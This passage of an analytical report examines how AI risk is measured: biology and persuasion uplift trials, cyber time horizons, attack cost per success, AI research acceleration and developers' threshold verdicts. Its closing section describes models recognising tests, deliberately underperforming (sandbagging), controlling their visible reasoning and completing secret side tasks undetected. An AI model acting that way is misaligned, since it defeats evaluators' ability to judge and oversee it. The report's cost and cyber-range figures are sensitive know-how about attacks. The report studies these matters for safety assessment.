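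The trial's records suggest that AI also helped less in practice. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the control group but got the right ones about as often. Models often gave them the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, which was the only task that fewer people completed in the AI group than in the control group. A wrong sequence ruins the experiment, even though it might lower a written plan's score by only a few marks.

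Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show how to handle cells in a way that text can't. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. In a long trial, the control group has time to find good protocols online, so AI's help in finding information may make people faster without making them more likely to succeed.

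Another explanation is that the participants used the models badly. They had only four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of sick cells might have let the model diagnose the problem. But the people who used AI most did no better at growing cells, so using it more would probably not have been enough on its own. The result could still change with newer models and more practised users.

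Before the trial's results appeared, Ho and Berg warned that laboratory studies may overstate uplift if the organizers provide equipment that an attacker would struggle to get, and may understate it because an attacker may have more time and determination than a volunteer. Both concerns apply to this trial. The participants had a working laboratory and never had to join the tasks into one continuous project, but they had to stop after eight weeks.

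In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) concluded that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. They based this on examples and did not compare people with and without AI. The laboratory result is evidence against a strong version of their claim, at least for novices with mid-2025 models. It provides little evidence about trained biologists, who would recognize a wrong sequence and know what to ask next.

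SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks uplift studies on biological tasks as the strongest possible evidence about AI and biological risk, and counts cheaper tests as weaker evidence. That ranking seems right when a trial has enough successes to compare, but a developer may learn less from a trial in which almost everyone fails than from a good question set.

### A proposal to measure uplift routinely

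Vaccaro and colleagues want developers to report uplift in harmful capability as routinely as benchmark scores. They propose comparing at least three conditions: people alone, people with AI, and AI alone. The trials described so far mostly compare the first two. Testing AI alone would show whether the person contributes anything or only relays the model's answer, and therefore whether an automated test could replace the trial.

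Their main measure is the score with AI divided by the score without it. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, and they would treat that as a warning that the model has given people a new ability. In a small trial, this rule would cause many false alarms. If the true chance of success were 2% with or without AI, and each group were as large as in the laboratory trial, there would be about a 17% chance that nobody in the control group succeeded and at least one person in the AI group did. The ratio is also limited by the ceiling described above. Both weaknesses are good reasons to publish the number of successes in each group alongside the ratio.

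Their statistical advice is more useful. They recommend trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, such as a fivefold increase. That threshold is high, since a twofold or threefold increase could matter too.

They also want developers to stop treating a non-significant result as evidence of safety and to use an equivalence test instead. In this test, a developer names in advance the largest effect it considers acceptable, and claims safety only if the data exclude anything larger. On the core tasks, the laboratory trial would have passed with a limit of three times the control group's rate and failed with a limit of twice that rate, so the verdict would depend on the chosen limit, which someone would have to defend publicly.

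Trials take months, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift between trials from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to earlier results. There are not yet enough results to fit such a formula, because their review lists only a handful of trials, which used different tasks and scoring, and four of the entries give no numerical result. The laboratory trial also found that models with very high scores on biology benchmarks had little effect.

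### Trials of persuasion

Persuasion is easier to test than biology, because researchers can safely try to change people's minds about ordinary policies and measure the result. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers were at UK AISI. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or human persuader, and then rated the policy again. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political.

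In these experiments, AI replaced the human persuader. The comparison shows whether a campaign could do better by using AI than by hiring people, but not how much AI helps a person persuade others.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
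| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The human persuaders had strong incentives, including a top prize of £1,000 open to all but the random workers. The debaters, four of them world champions, also chose the policies and had about eight hours of paid preparation. No human persuader did clearly better than the AI average.

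The coaching experiment comes closest to an uplift trial. The debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point (confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), which left them far less persuasive than the AI. They would presumably have been nearly as persuasive as the AI if it had written their messages.

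The AI seems to be more persuasive because it writes more. It averaged 294 words per message and replied within a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. The AI's advantage may therefore be smaller on platforms where messages are short, and a campaign that made false claims would not necessarily be less persuasive.

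The fourth experiment measured donations. After a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' own effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference between the AI's effect and the canvassers' is 14.7 pence, with a narrower interval of 11.3 to 18.1. The stakes were also low, since people were giving away part of a small bonus from the study.

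Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. A campaign to swing an election would therefore have to reach people shortly before they voted, or keep reaching them. Fading matters less for fraud, because the effect has to last only until the victim sends the money.

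## Measures of time, cost and scale

Most uplift trials fix how long people may work and record how well they do. An attacker also cares how quickly and cheaply success comes, and how often it can be repeated. Four quantities describe this, and they are easy to confuse:

- Human time is how long a skilled person would need for the task. Time horizons use this unit.
- Model time is how long the model takes.
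- Cost per success is what an attacker spends, on average, for each attempt that works, including the cost of the failures.
- Scale is how many attempts or targets a given budget buys.

Models and humans can take very different amounts of time on the same task. According to Digital Today, GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve a reverse-engineering task, which involves working out how a program functions. UK AISI estimated that a human security expert might need about 12 hours. By that estimate, the model was roughly 70 times as fast, but time horizons are based on human time, so this would count as a 12-hour task.

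### How success rates become a time horizon

To estimate a time horizon, researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks and have the model attempt the same tasks. Models usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. The researchers then fit a curve to this decline, typically a logistic one:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, p(t) is the model's chance of success, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance is 50%, so H is the 50% time horizon.

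For example, if H is two hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on a 30-minute task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour task. Its time horizon is two hours at a 50% success rate but half an hour at 80%, so a headline figure that omits the success rate could be wrong by a factor of four.

A time horizon expresses task success in hours. The calculation ignores how long the model worked but depends heavily on how long the human testers took. If the testers had known the software less well and taken twice as long on every task, the model's time horizon would double. The doubling time would not change, because every model's horizon would be twice as long. Trends are therefore more reliable than individual values, as long as the tasks and testers stay comparable.

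Fitting the curve also requires some tasks that the model fails. If a model solves nearly every task, researchers can't tell whether its horizon is slightly longer than the longest task or ten times as long. METR ran into this problem in May 2026, when it considered estimates above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

### Doubling times in cyber and in general work

In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that time horizons on cyber tasks were doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate for the 80% horizon to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The earlier estimate implies growth of about 2.8 times a year, and the later one almost 6 times.

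Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* notes that this could be a new trend or a single jump. Results from two models released close together are not enough to tell which it is.

The February estimate was also based on attempts limited to 2.5 million tokens each. UK AISI later found that raising such limits changes both the measured capability of models and how fast frontier models appear to improve. A low limit restricts strong models most, as the time limit in ExploitGym did, so it probably makes recent improvement look slower than it was. UK AISI also calls its set of cyber tasks narrow, so the doubling time may not apply to cyberattacks in general.

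METR's time horizons cover a broader range of work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) updated METR's measurements of public models with a new set of tasks, some of which would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Time horizons double about every 3.6 months, which would mean tenfold growth in a year.

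These values need more caution than METR's earlier ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the human times for the new long tasks as estimates, whereas testers had completed the tasks in the original set. Timing people on week-long tasks is expensive, but if METR's estimates are too high, the horizons will be too long.

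METR also tried tasks that require judgment, and the models did much worse. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that this weakness makes time horizons badly misleading. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which models handle much shorter tasks in real work than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% reliability also grew much more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predict. He argues that tests favour tasks a computer can grade, while real work is messier.

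This is a good objection to using a time horizon to predict when AI will replace researchers. It applies less to cyberattacks, because in a real attack, as in a test, the attacker can often check immediately whether an exploit worked. Other things are harder for the attacker to check, such as whether the defenders have noticed the attack.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, the hardest cyber range UK AISI has built, is one of the few tests with published figures for success, model time and cost. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research, divided into corporate, management and research sections. A model has to take control of the research section by recovering the hash (a scrambled form) of its administrator's password.

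UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the main result: both Astra models solved the range in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards off, and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Mathur gives the number of runs, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the times and costs:

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
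| Completed runs solved | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.

Median cost divided by median time is about $11 an hour for the newer model and $10 for the older one. These rates are similar, so the newer model seems to have been cheaper because it finished sooner. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Headlines used this run, but the median is a better guide to what an attacker should expect.

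A model that succeeds in 12 out of 12 runs may still fail in others. If its true success rate were 78%, it would succeed in all 12 about 5% of the time, and an attacker would need only about 1.3 attempts per success on average.

The models had an easier start than UK AISI intended. A misconfigured router let them disguise connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, although they still had no login details. UK AISI called this position "assumed compromise", meaning that the attacker is already inside. The $168 therefore excludes the cost of part of the break-in, which might have been expensive or might have stopped some runs altogether. UK AISI plans to test future models starting both outside and inside the network.

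Besides the lack of a security team, other conditions favoured the models. The network's machines had automated protection, but one set of Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the newest security updates. However, UK AISI regards the result as a minimum, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A larger budget, better tools or a human guiding the model could improve it.

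If the network had defenders, model time could affect whether an attack succeeded, as well as its cost. For example, if a security team investigated every suspicious login within 24 hours, a 15-hour attack could be over before anyone looked, while a 43-hour attack would probably still be in progress. A test without defenders would count both attacks as equally successful.

### The cost of a success

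The cost of an attempt says little unless the success rate is also known. The basic formula is:

cost per success = average cost per attempt ÷ success rate

If an attempt costs $100 and succeeds three times in ten, an attacker needs on average 1/0.3, or about 3.3, attempts per success, which cost about $333. At this success rate, about 3% of attackers who make ten attempts will spend $1,000 without a success.

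The average cost per attempt has to include failed attempts, which may cost more than successful ones because the model keeps working until it reaches its limit. Suppose successful attempts cost $65 each and failed ones $115. If three attempts in ten succeed, the average cost is $100 per attempt and $333 per success. A report that counted only the successful attempts would give the cost per success as $65, about a fifth of the real figure.

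This is not a problem for Zero Energy, where every completed run by the two Astra models succeeded. But UK AISI's figures are medians, and the total cost of many attacks depends on the mean. If three runs cost $100, $168 and $600, the median is $168 and the mean is $289, so an attacker who budgeted $168 per run would run out of money.

Cost per success can also reverse a ranking based on capability. For example, if a strong model succeeds 80% of the time at $40 per attempt and a weak one succeeds 10% of the time at $2, the strong model costs $50 per success and the weak one $20. An attacker with many possible targets might prefer the weak model if failures had no other consequences.

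Comparing models at a fixed budget matters most for open-weight models. UK AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that the open models are much cheaper to run and that attackers can easily bypass their safeguards. UK AISI and CAISI also tested Kimi K3 together, and their headline finding was that it trails the leading closed US models on cyber capability. That finding alone doesn't show which model would give an attacker the most successes for the same money.

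### The rest of the attacker's bill

An attacker would need more than the tokens, so their price is only part of the expense of an attack. UK AISI tested the Astra models without their safeguards, whereas a criminal would have to get past those safeguards or use another model. UK AISI points out that a real attacker would also have to gain initial access to the network and avoid or outpace any security team. The attacker may also need servers, stolen accounts and people who can turn the stolen data into money.

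These other costs can make cheaper models matter less than they seem to. If they are $5,000 per attack, a fall in model costs from $429 to $168 lowers the total by about 5%, from $5,429 to $5,168. If they are only $50, the total falls by more than half. Tests rarely provide enough information to tell which case is more realistic, and the answer probably differs between a crude extortion attempt and a long espionage operation.

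A further complication is that attackers can reuse their work. If an attack costs F to develop and c to carry out against each target, then the average cost for N targets is:

average cost per target = F/N + c

For instance, if an attack costs $5,000 to develop and $10 per target, attacking one target costs $5,010, but attacking a thousand costs an average of $15 each. For an attacker with many targets, the cost per target, c, matters far more than the cost of the first success.

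Zero Energy does not measure c, because GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the same network 12 times and started afresh in each run. The $168 figure is therefore the typical cost of a first break-in. If the model could keep its tools and notes, breaking into an identical network would presumably cost less. Breaking into a network with different software might cost as much as the first, or more. Evaluators could measure this by giving the model a series of related networks and recording how the cost changes from one to the next.

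Quantro Security's *The $3 Exploit* (2026) comes closer to measuring scale. The company ran AI agents on 3,029 published software flaws, and they produced working exploits for 2,183 of them, or 72%. The median cost was $2.83 and the median time was 11 minutes. Not counting failed attempts, one agent working at that speed would need about 17 days to produce all 2,183 exploits, and 100 agents working in parallel would need about four hours.

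Quantro sells security services, so it benefits from alarming results, and the firm that verified the findings was also its research partner. The exploits were proofs of concept, which show that a flaw is usable but not that an attacker could use it to break into thousands of companies. The study's design is still useful because it reports successes, failures, cost and time over a large number of flaws. A safety institute could do the same with a sample of realistic targets.

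System cards almost never report how many targets a model can attack in a given time (throughput) or how much it costs to attack each additional target. The closest figures are usually the cost or duration of a single task.

### Speed in AI research

The danger in AI research is that models could speed it up, but making one program faster does not speed up research as a whole by the same amount. Two OpenAI tests, NanoGPT and KernelGen, involve making programs faster. NanoGPT is named after a small public program for training language models, which programmers compete to speed up. KernelGen concerns kernels, the low-level routines that run on AI chips. If a model makes such a program run twice as fast, researchers get results from that program sooner, but their other work takes as long as before.

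A simple formula gives the effect on the whole project. If a share f of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest does not change, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If coding takes up half of a project's time and becomes ten times as fast, the whole project becomes only about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double its speed. Researchers may get around this limit by replacing slow work with more code, for example by testing ideas they would otherwise have thought through. The amount of code they write is therefore a poor guide to how fast research is progressing. Kwa, a METR researcher, has modelled how the two are related, but some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

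Anthropic's criterion is a sustained doubling of the company's pace of development attributable to AI. This measures the danger more directly than a programming test does, but the company has to choose a measure of progress and decide what the normal pace was before it can estimate AI's share of any increase.

In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first detailed outside attempt to assess this acceleration at the company. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on staff, computing power and model performance, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

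METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This comparison treats every point as an equal amount of progress, which may not be true for an index built from tests of varying difficulty.

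The result depends a lot on METR's method of analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the benchmarks, and 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR judged overall that the pace had about doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in real work. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster.

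METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If AI caused 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, then AI alone increased the pace by 0.72, to about 1.7 times the old rate. At that share, AI alone would have doubled the pace only if the total pace had risen to at least 2.25 times the old rate. METR's confidence interval includes 2.25, so it is possible, but not established, that AI alone doubled the pace.

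METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of July 2026 were low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further and thought that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

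Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a research acceleration of 1.7, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. A system card's estimate can therefore be out of date when it is published, since the company may already be using stronger models to speed up its research.

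Employees gave much higher estimates in informal polls, saying that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and individual productivity differs from the company's overall pace. METR (2026) had made a similar criticism in May, when its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk.

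Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence behind METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drives the acceleration would help other companies go faster too. That concern is reasonable for research methods, but it is less clear why it applies to all the evidence of how large the acceleration is.

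## Expert judgement and the step from scores to a verdict

Someone has to interpret a test score or trial result to reach a verdict about danger, so developers also ask specialists to use the model and judge how much it would help an attacker.

Expert judgement is the oldest kind of evidence in system cards. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI asked more than 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk to look for dangers, and it published their findings mostly as prose. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 alone would not enable someone to develop a weapon of mass destruction, but it thought the model could shorten the research by finding obscure public information and explaining it to a non-expert. The findings were not scored on a scale, so readers could not easily compare them with results for a later model.

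In expert red teaming, a specialist follows whatever line of attack looks promising and may find a danger that nobody thought to write a question about. Graded exercises are more structured. Participants use the model to write a plan or report, and other experts score it for qualities such as feasibility. Developers usually publish some of the scores and a short account of the model's strengths and weaknesses. They keep the plans secret because a good one could help an attacker.

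Experts often disagree, and few people have the right expertise. Suppose graders' scores on a 10-point scale typically differ from the average by 2 points. The average of three graders then has a standard error of 2/√3, or about 1.2 points, so a one-point improvement from one model to the next could easily be due to the choice of graders. With twelve graders, the standard error would be about 0.6 points.

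### The Claude Mythos 5.2 exercise

Anthropic's exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2 had two scenarios, one about bacteriophages and one about rare earths, with 16 participants each, according to system card passages that the blogger thezvi quotes. Bacteriophages infect only bacteria, so that scenario was presumably a safe substitute for work on a dangerous virus. The participants worked in teams and had 16 hours to produce a report with the model's help.

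A team of phage experts submitted the highest-rated report, but no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. At eight hours a day, 15 days is 120 hours, or 7.5 times the 16-hour limit.

The two results measure different things, time saved and feasibility. A team that produces an unworkable plan in two days instead of fifteen has saved a lot of time without getting much closer to a weapon. The time saved matters more if the plan has only one or two faults that an expert could correct, but a feasibility score of 3 does not distinguish such a plan from one that is wrong throughout.

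Anthropic found the model highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data, but worse at recognizing what was new and which technical details mattered. For example, it cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work. The teams also had serious problems with the software they used to access the model, so better tools might have improved the reports even with the same model.

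### Estimating what people would have done without the model

The exercise had no control group, so the graders had to estimate how one would have performed. People are not very good at this. Forecasts for the laboratory trial described earlier were well above the actual results for both groups.

The participants' own estimates have another weakness. In the phage scenario, 13 of the 16 said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2, as did 14 of the 16 in the other scenario. Someone who would have needed 17 hours would give the same answer as someone who would have needed a year. Members of the same team also shared the work and probably discussed it, so the 32 answers are not independent.

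Still, an expert who has written many research plans should have a fair idea of how long a literature review takes. Estimates also take much less expert time than a trial. A control group working for 15 days would need nearly eight times as many hours as the AI group, and few phage experts could spare that much time.

A comparison between two models can be useful even if the estimates are biased. If graders always overestimated the time by half, the true figures would be 10 days for Mythos 5.2 and 5.6 for Opus 5.5, but the ratio would still be about 1.8. The comparison is valid only if the graders and teams were similar in both exercises. The estimates may also depend on the length of the reports, because a long report takes more time to reproduce even if the extra pages add nothing.

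Anthropic could check its graders cheaply by having a few teams write reports without the model. If the graders estimated 15 days and the teams took six, readers would know how far to trust the other estimates.

### Two experts and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI used a much smaller panel to test whether GPT-6.2 Astra could help someone think of new biological threats. According to the system card passage that Turner quotes, it invited two leading experts in pandemic science to use a railfree version of the model in a secure environment. The experts tried to get sensitive, non-public information with short, open-ended prompts, like those an attacker without specialist knowledge might use when starting to look for dangerous ideas.

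The two experts concluded that the model was weak at this and "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. OpenAI published this verdict without the specific findings because drawing attention to a dangerous idea could cause harm. That is a good reason for secrecy, but readers then have to trust the experts' judgment of material they cannot see.

The test also doesn't measure how much the model could help an expert, which matters for OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology. An expert would ask narrower questions, supply unpublished data and reject bad suggestions. Short prompts show what the model offers someone who knows little and might not recognize a good idea among the bad ones.

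### Why Opus 5.5 is in CB-1 but not CB-2

Anthropic's biology verdict on Claude Opus 5.5 depended heavily on its verdicts on earlier models. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably reached CB-1, the threshold for helping novices make known weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of that part of the system card, gives two reasons. The model could provide specific, usable information that saved even experts a lot of time, and it was good at combining knowledge from different fields.

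The first reason depends on inferring how a model would help beginners from how it helps experts. A model that saves an expert time probably contains information a beginner lacks, but the beginner may be unable to use it. Anthropic's trial of written virology protocols provides more direct evidence on the question.

After that, there was little doubt that models of similar ability had reached CB-1. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* notes that when the model came out, Anthropic treated it as having reached every threshold that earlier models had reached. Anthropic also treated Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1.

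CB-2, the threshold for models that could replace the experts needed to make new weapons, was harder to judge. According to Anthropic's system card, the company decided in June that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this decision much less clear than for previous models. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it decided, again with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 also fell short.

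Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later. Anthropic found that it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the biology and chemistry tests and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered "disqualifying" in the earlier model. These weaknesses limited the earlier model's ability to replace scarce experts.

Anthropic's accounts of similar models suggest what the weaknesses were. Anthropic said previous models shared the poor judgment seen in the Mythos 5.2 exercise. It also said Opus 5 checked its own work unproductively and tended to overcomplicate tasks.

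Such weaknesses can keep a model below the CB-2 threshold, however high its other scores are, because an expert's work requires several abilities together. If a model can read every relevant paper but cannot tell which experiment is worth doing, its users still need an expert to choose. The threshold is therefore a poor measure of how much a model could help a team that already has such an expert. A model could fall well short of it and still save that team months of work.

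Some outside evidence supports the idea that current models lack judgment. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* mentions limitations in the OpenAI model's judgment and perspective, though the model occasionally volunteered hazardous information, such as an analysis of which viral mutations might cause a pandemic. METR's evaluation of Opus 5.5 covered only AI research, so it did not check the biology verdict.

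This way of deciding can miss gradual change. Opus 5.5 was close to Mythos 5.1, and Mythos 5.2 was a modest improvement on both, but several modest improvements can add up to a model that no longer resembles the first. The threshold for novel weapons has also changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated version, so "not CB-2" may have meant something slightly different in September than in June.

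### When uncertainty counts as a yes

OpenAI's High level for biology is close to CB-1, because both concern people with limited training and known threats. In June 2025, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Fortune (2025) that the company was more worried about people replicating threats familiar to experts than about completely new ones. OpenAI later classed GPT-6 Astra as High only as a precaution.

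Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached certain levels in its own framework. Anthropic had reasoned similarly about Claude Opus 4 in 2025. For CB-2, though, Anthropic concluded despite its uncertainty that its models had not reached the threshold.

How a developer treats uncertainty can therefore decide the verdict. Suppose two developers agree on every test result, and the evidence leaves a 30% chance that a model has reached a given capability level. The developer that acts unless it can rule the level out will add safeguards, while the one that acts only if the model has probably reached it will add none.

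The stricter rule makes sense when the harm would be catastrophic and the safeguards have few drawbacks. It is harder to justify if the safeguards block a lot of legitimate research. For Opus 5.5, the CB-2 verdict probably had smaller immediate consequences than it might seem, because Anthropic had already given the model the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

### Which result would have changed the verdict?

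Like Reed and colleagues in 2025, thezvi complains that developers do not state which results would have changed their conclusions. He agrees that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but argues that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides by general impression. He wants to know how much higher the numbers would have to be to meet the threshold.

Similar scores on cyber tests can lead to different verdicts. Mythos 5.2 nearly saturated ExploitBench and solved 341 of 869 ExploitGym tasks, or 39%. Astra scored 100% and 42.4% on the same two tests. Yet OpenAI judged that Astra had reached its Critical level, while Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached Tier 2, its higher level for cyber.

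Both verdicts could be right. Anthropic's Tier 2 requires a model to run whole cyber operations on its own, develop new offensive capabilities and adapt to keep its access. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level through exploits alone, and OpenAI also had evidence from its hardened browser and operating system. But a reader who saw only the two scores could not have predicted the different outcomes.

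A numerical threshold can be just as contentious. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is met when AI doubles the company's rate of progress. Its card for Mythos 5.2 estimated that progress was 1.88 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When Anthropic refitted its statistical model 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or higher. thezvi argues that Anthropic therefore could not confidently deny having reached the threshold.

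His objection is weaker if the 1.88 includes progress from other causes, as METR's similar estimate did. If AI's share was 80%, as METR tentatively estimated, the total would have to reach 2.25 to meet the threshold, and Anthropic's interval only just includes that figure. The share is uncertain, so Anthropic had reason to think the threshold had not been met, but could not be sure.

The day after the release, Anthropic announced in an update to its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold after all. The policy covers acceleration that the company either observes or expects, and Anthropic based its new conclusion on what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones or a new test result.

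Developers reply that a threshold describes a real-world ability that no single score captures. Anthropic's scaling policy of February 2026 puts less weight on tests that rule a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card. This is reasonable because tests quickly stop being informative. If Anthropic had in 2025 tied CB-2 to a score on a question set, a model could have reached that score by knowing more facts, without any of the judgment the threshold requires.

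But overall assessments are harder to check, and developers increasingly depend on them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic was less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2, an unreleased model, because the company's most concrete tasks no longer registered improvements. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi had already warned that Anthropic's process was breaking down, although he thought the company was right to release Opus 4.6.

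A developer can state its criterion in advance without making a single score decisive. Anthropic, for example, could announce that it would treat CB-2 as reached if half the expert teams scored above 6 for feasibility and graders no longer found the usual failures of judgment. It could still depart from that rule, but it would have to explain why. The main risk is that a company under commercial pressure might tune its models or its exercise to stay just below the threshold.

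### Models that recognize a test

All these judgments assume that the model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is probably being tested. Many tests have features that real work lacks, such as a fictional company or a suspiciously convenient password. A model may mention these features in its written reasoning, or it may detect them without mentioning them.

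Help Net Security reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic said this made their behavior in real settings harder to predict. Anthropic's August risk report lists the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. OpenAI cautioned in an update to its Astra card that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

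Evaluation awareness affects the two main kinds of test differently. A model that detects signs that it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would in a test of propensity, but deliberately underperform (or "sandbag") in a test of capability. For example, a model that can answer 75% of the questions but deliberately misses one in five of those will score 60%.

A capability score is therefore best treated as a lower bound, once evaluators have ruled out leaked answers and faulty graders, which can make it too high. A model that writes a working exploit must be able to write one, but a model with that ability can easily fail. It may fail deliberately, which is called sandbagging, but ordinary causes such as a short time limit or a poor prompt are probably much more common.

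Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no instances of sandbagging, but this is weaker evidence that none occurred if the model is good at hiding it. Anthropic also found that the model was among its most capable at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing secret side tasks undetected. It took this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor.

This matters especially for CB-2, because Anthropic's verdict depends on things its models do badly. A grader cannot tell from a plan full of shallow citations whether the model could have written a better one. Nothing published suggests that Claude models deliberately underperformed in these exercises, and they seem to show the same poor judgment in harmless work.

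Evaluators can sometimes recover a model's hidden ability by briefly training it on examples of good answers. This works best for tasks where they already have such answers, such as known software flaws. For the design of new biological threats, they would first have to write the dangerous plans themselves.

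## Which contributions to harm are hardly measured

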